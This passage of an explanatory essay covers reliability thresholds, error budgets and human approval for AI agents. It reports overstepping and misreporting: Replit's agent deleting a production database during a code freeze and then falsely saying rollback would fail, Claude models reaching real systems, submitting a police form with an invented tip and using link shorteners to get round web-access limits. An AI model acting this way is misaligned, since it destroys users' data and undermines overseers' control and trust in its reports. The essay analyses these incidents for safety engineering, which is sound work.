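Per-step thresholds, like aviation's separate limits, can work even if errors are related. If each step errs at most 0.5% of the time when all earlier steps were right, the success rates multiply, and at least 90.5% of refunds will be correct.

The operator has to measure the 0.5% with tests that start each step from the records, instructions and conversation that a real run would have reached by then. Tests that start each step from a tidy, newly prepared case can give a lower error rate than the agent will have in use. Ruiqi Zhao found in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a longer list of numbers in the prompt made Qwen3-8B less accurate on the same early steps of an arithmetic problem.

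A step must also count as correct only if it doesn't damage anything that later steps depend on. An agent's fix for one bug can pass its test and still make the next bug harder to fix. Per-step thresholds therefore suit processes with a fixed list of steps, a definite test for each result and little hidden state, such as the refund or the puzzle.

An operator needs an end-to-end requirement when the agent chooses its own steps, because nobody can list or count them in advance. The operator also needs one when only the final result shows whether a step was right, as with an early design decision in a large program.

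Some failures also don't occur in any one step. In 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the data that Wang and colleagues used, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A per-step error rate would not have counted these failures. In the nine *APIFlow-Bench* chains, 77% of failed runs left the service in the correct state and failed only because the agent gave a wrong or incomplete answer. Operators who tested only the changes to the service would have passed these runs.

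Even with an end-to-end requirement, per-step failure rates help locate the problem. If refunds fail 5% of the time and one step accounts for most of the failures, the shop knows where to add a check.

### Agents that hand work to other agents

When one agent passes work to another, the second usually sees only a message, not the evidence behind it. In ten of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different task, so the agents that produced the answer never saw the real question. Even if each of those agents had met a strict limit on its own errors, the user would still have received the wrong answer.

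Adding a reviewer may not stop errors from spreading between agents. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted one false statement in the first agent's instructions. In five of the six multi-agent systems they tested, including some with agents assigned to review the work, every agent eventually adopted the statement. An ordinary mistake might spread less easily, since agents have more reason to trust their instructions than another agent's message.

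The error rate on correct inputs isn't enough to describe an agent that takes its input from another agent. Suppose the first agent passes on a wrong order number in 2% of cases, and the second makes an error on 1% of correct inputs. If the second agent also corrects half of the wrong numbers, about 2% of the final results are wrong. If it corrects none, about 3% are. Its error rate on correct inputs is the same in both cases, so the operator also has to test it on wrong ones.

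Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, build on this idea by measuring how each agent responds to errors in its input and using the results to predict how errors travel through the whole system. Across six workflows, the rank correlation between predicted and actual results averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical model. A good ranking can help an operator decide which agent to fix first, but a model can rank every case correctly and still underestimate all the rates. To show that wrong payments stay below 1 in 10,000, the operator has to test the agents together.

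## Coding agents with access to live systems

For most software work, no regulator limits how often an AI agent may break something, so each organisation sets its own rules. A coding agent reads files, runs commands and edits programs. The stakes depend largely on whether it works on a test copy or on the production system, the live version that customers use. A faulty command that may waste an afternoon on a test copy can delete customers' records on the production system.

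### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted his production database even though he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. He had also told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), and to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

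The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved version, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, but in a post quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". As The Stack points out, Replit's quick-start guide already explained that a rollback reverses database changes. The false answer could have done more lasting damage than the deletion, because Lemkin might have given up on data he could still restore.

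Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible" and offered a refund. The company began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its rollback system and developed a mode for planning changes with the agent without risking live code. The separation matters most because an agent with no access to the production database can't delete it, even if it follows none of its instructions. Lemkin's instructions may have made a deletion less likely, but nobody had measured by how much.

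At about the same time that Replit's agent deleted a user's data, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted the files of a user who was only trying it out, according to Vanlightly.

### Claude on other people's systems

The separation between test environments and live systems can also fail. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

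According to BTW Media, the models were pursuing the targets the tests had set, and they found weaknesses such as poor passwords. A limit on how often a model disobeys would therefore not have addressed the main problem, the live connection. One incident dated from January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. An isolated network needs regular checks, as does the standby pump in the aviation example.

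These incidents don't give a useful failure rate, which would count only runs in which a model had both a hacking task and a live connection. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 records of test runs, or 1 in 47,000. A wider search of about 481 million records found the same three, the fourth, which Anthropic had discovered since the first search, and no others as severe, or 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower mainly because the wider search included many runs that had nothing to do with hacking.

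We also don't know how many incidents the search missed. It found all four known incidents, but a search that detects only 47% of incidents would do the same about 5% of the time.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes less severe cases. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the form was a police department's and that Claude filled it in with an invented tip.

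Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. Rijo notes that the company did not publish the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred.

The new tools blocked every case in the October report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases. To show with 95% confidence that the tools miss fewer than 1% of such actions, Anthropic would need about 300 new and varied examples, and the tools would have to block all of them. Replit and Anthropic responded to their incidents by restricting access, and neither announced a maximum error rate.

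### Error budgets

Software companies have a numerical method for managing ordinary failures. It comes from site reliability engineering, which began at Google and treats running large online services as an engineering problem. A team sets a target, such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly, and the remaining 0.1% is its error budget. A service with 10 million requests a month may fail on 10,000 of them. If the target is 99.9% availability, the budget is about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month.

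The team can keep releasing new features until the error budget runs out. It then stops releases and works on reliability until the service meets its target again. Everyone knows in advance what result would stop releases. Utah's agreement with Doctronic did not specify such a result for the phases of its trial.

The same method can be used to decide how much autonomy an agent gets. Suppose a company lets an agent make 2,000 production changes a month and accepts that 0.5% of them will cause a failure that customers notice, which gives a budget of ten failures. If the agent causes six in the first ten days, it is on course for 18, and the company can start requiring approval for every change before the budget runs out.

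A budget of this size separates good agents from bad ones fairly well. An agent that fails on 1% of changes on average would exceed it in about 99% of months, while one that fails on 0.25% would exceed it in about 1%. An agent exactly at the 0.5% limit would exceed it in about 42% of months, so a single month over budget isn't strong evidence that the agent has become worse.

This works because the failures are common enough to count. But if the company will accept one permanently deleted database per 100,000 changes, the monthly budget is 0.02 deletions. The first deletion would use up 50 months' budget, with no smaller overrun beforehand to warn anyone.

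Measuring an error budget in downtime can also hide damage. If engineers restore a deleted database in 20 minutes, the outage uses less than half of the 43-minute budget, even if it leaves the database without the day's orders. An error budget limits the average error rate, so severe failures need a separate rule.

### Rules by type of action

One such rule depends on whether anyone can undo an action.

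| Type of action | Example | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Opening an error log | Allow, but only for the data that the task needs |
| Reversible write | Editing a separate copy of the code | Allow, keep the old version and count failures against the error budget |
| Irreversible write | Deleting data that has no backup | Require a person's approval |

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* uses three criteria to decide how closely to monitor an agent: the stakes of its actions, their reversibility, and what its design and access allow it to do (its "affordances"). The paper's examples of irreversible actions include deleting data, sending messages and starting financial transactions. An agent that chooses and combines its own tools needs closer monitoring than one with fixed tools and a fixed workflow. Partnership on AI recommends checks before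 an action, during it and across several steps, but doesn't propose numerical limits.

The three criteria have to be applied together. Sending a routine email is irreversible, but it would rarely justify a review under the earlier cost-based threshold. A company can restart a payment system after an hour, but it may have lost thousands of sales by then.

Reversibility depends on the system as well as the command. Replit's rollback made the deletion reversible, and without it, the same command might have destroyed the data permanently. But a Replit rollback also discards everything done since the saved version, including the user's edits. If a shop restores a database from six hours earlier, it loses six hours of orders unless it has another record of them. An operator should practise restoring the data before classing a deletion as reversible. The operator should also make that decision itself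 rather than leave it to the agent, because Replit's agent was wrong about whether its deletion could be undone.

Reading can also cause harm. Two of the behaviours in Anthropic's October report, obtaining restricted data and getting around limits on web access, could consist entirely of reading. Rules that cover only changes would miss them, so an agent also needs limits on what it may read.

### How many actions need approval

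Asking for approval only before irreversible actions would greatly reduce the number of requests. Anthropic found that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls appeared irreversible. If that share held for an agent making 1,000 calls a day, a person would have eight actions to approve instead of 1,000. They could spend five minutes on each of the eight and finish in 40 minutes, while spending only ten seconds on each of the 1,000 would take two hours and 47 minutes.

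Irreversibility is only part of the risk. Anthropic also had Claude rate the calls for risk from 1 to 10, then averaged the ratings for groups of similar calls. Deploying fixes to production web applications averaged 3.6, although engineers can often reverse a bad fix. The highest average in Anthropic's published examples was 6.0, for hiding code that steals access keys, but the company believes many of the riskiest groups were security tests. Operators can use the ratings to compare actions but not to set a failure limit, because the ratings aren't probabilities or losses.

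People also appeared to be involved less often in harder work, with involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. The drop may be because approving every step becomes impractical as tasks get longer. The tasks with the most chances for error may therefore get the least supervision per step.

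### What happens to approval with experience

People who receive too many approval requests may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, provide indirect evidence of this. By default, users have to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

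Fatigue and well-founded trust may each explain some of this increase. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each action to monitoring the work. The data can't show how carefully people read the requests they still approved by hand.

Monitoring can reasonably replace approval when an agent spends half an hour editing code, because a user who notices a mistake can stop it and undo the edits. It works poorly when the agent can delete a database in a second, before a user can step in. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. In about a third, users corrected the agent or gave it missing technical context, and in 17% they interrupted because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

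Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. Anthropic sells the agent, so it benefits from fewer interruptions, but Partnership on AI also warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm people. These concerns are a good reason to request approval less often, but they don't justify removing it for irreversible actions.

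An organisation can measure approval fatigue by planting dangerous requests among real ones, with safeguards that stop the planted requests from taking effect. If a reviewer approves ten of 50 planted requests, their catch rate is about 80%. That figure is a much better basis for a reliability requirement than assuming that every request gets a careful reading. The test should run on ordinary busy days, since a reviewer who expects a test will probably read more carefully.

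### Automated checks instead of a person

Some companies let automated tests decide whether an agent's change can go live. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. In July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents allowed some production changes on automated checks alone or planned to within a year. In August, the figure fell to 56%, while the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

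The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them from organisations with agents. Even if those 118 were a random sample, the 56% figure would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. If July's group was about the same size, the margin for the difference would be about 12 points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain a 19-point fall.

In the August survey, 53% of respondents also had the final say over AI purchases, compared with 44% in July. This probably doesn't explain the fall, because in July those people were more willing than others to allow unreviewed changes. With August's mix of respondents, July's figure would have been roughly 77%.

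Still, the two surveys questioned separate groups of volunteers, so they can't show that any organisation changed its mind. *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap* gives VentureBeat's June figure as 66%, and *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up* gives the sample as 157. A rise from 66% to 75% and a fall to 56% within three months is faster than most companies rewrite their release rules. Differences in who answered, or in which respondents each percentage includes, probably account for part of the change. The surveys are better evidence that organisations disagree about unreviewed changes than that most are becoming more cautious.

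Agents that pass tests before release can still fail afterwards. In August, 61% of respondents whose organisations run such tests said that at least one agent or AI feature had passed and then failed customers in the previous 12 months. That figure doesn't measure how often releases fail, and it could be high even if failures are rare. A company that releases 1,000 changes a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing customers, has a 63% chance of at least one failure.

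Trust in automated evaluation doesn't seem to follow reported failures closely. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share of organisations fully trusting it nearly tripled between June and July, while the share reporting failures stayed the same. The increase came mainly from organisations that had not yet had a failure. By the rule of three, a company with 50 releases and no failures can only be confident that its failure rate is below about 6%.

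### Sorting by action or by use

Sorting risks by action suits an agent with many purposes. In one morning, a coding agent might correct a spelling mistake, edit a payroll program and restart a server. The EU AI Act's risk tiers depend on a system's intended purpose, which is hard to specify in advance for such an agent. A rule that requires approval before deleting data applies to every task, and ordinary software can enforce it when the agent attempts a deletion.

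The same action can carry different stakes in different systems. Restarting a server may briefly take a canteen's lunch menu offline, or it may interrupt a hospital's emergency calls. Researchers at Princeton University want reliability thresholds to depend on how an agent is used, with stricter ones for a customer service agent that handles money than for an internal research assistant.

Many companies already limit which tasks they give agents. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, 43% trusted agents only with limited or routine operational tasks, and 39% restricted them to supervised uses or less important processes, according to Fortune (2025). Two companies that sell automation and cloud services sponsored the survey.

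Sorting by action can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. In one of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created an account, published a software package, got code to run and used credentials. Programmers routinely do each of these things, so a check on one action at a time could have approved them all. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actions are irreversible has the same limitation, because the company could classify only individual calls, not sequences of calls.

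A cumulative limit, like the shared risk budget described earlier, can solve the problem for repeated actions. An agent that may delete up to 100 records at a time could remove 100,000 in 1,000 deletions, but a limit of 500 records a day would stop it after five deletions of 100 records each.

Chains of different actions are harder to limit because there is no single quantity to add up. An operator can monitor the whole sequence, but it may be simpler to withhold a permission that a harmful chain would need. For example, an agent that fixes bugs on a company's website rarely needs permission to publish software packages for strangers to install.

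An organisation can combine the two approaches by basing an agent's access to systems on its purpose, and the need for approval on the type of action. The agent that maintains the canteen's website could restart its server without approval, while the agent for the hospital's emergency system would need approval to restart its own.
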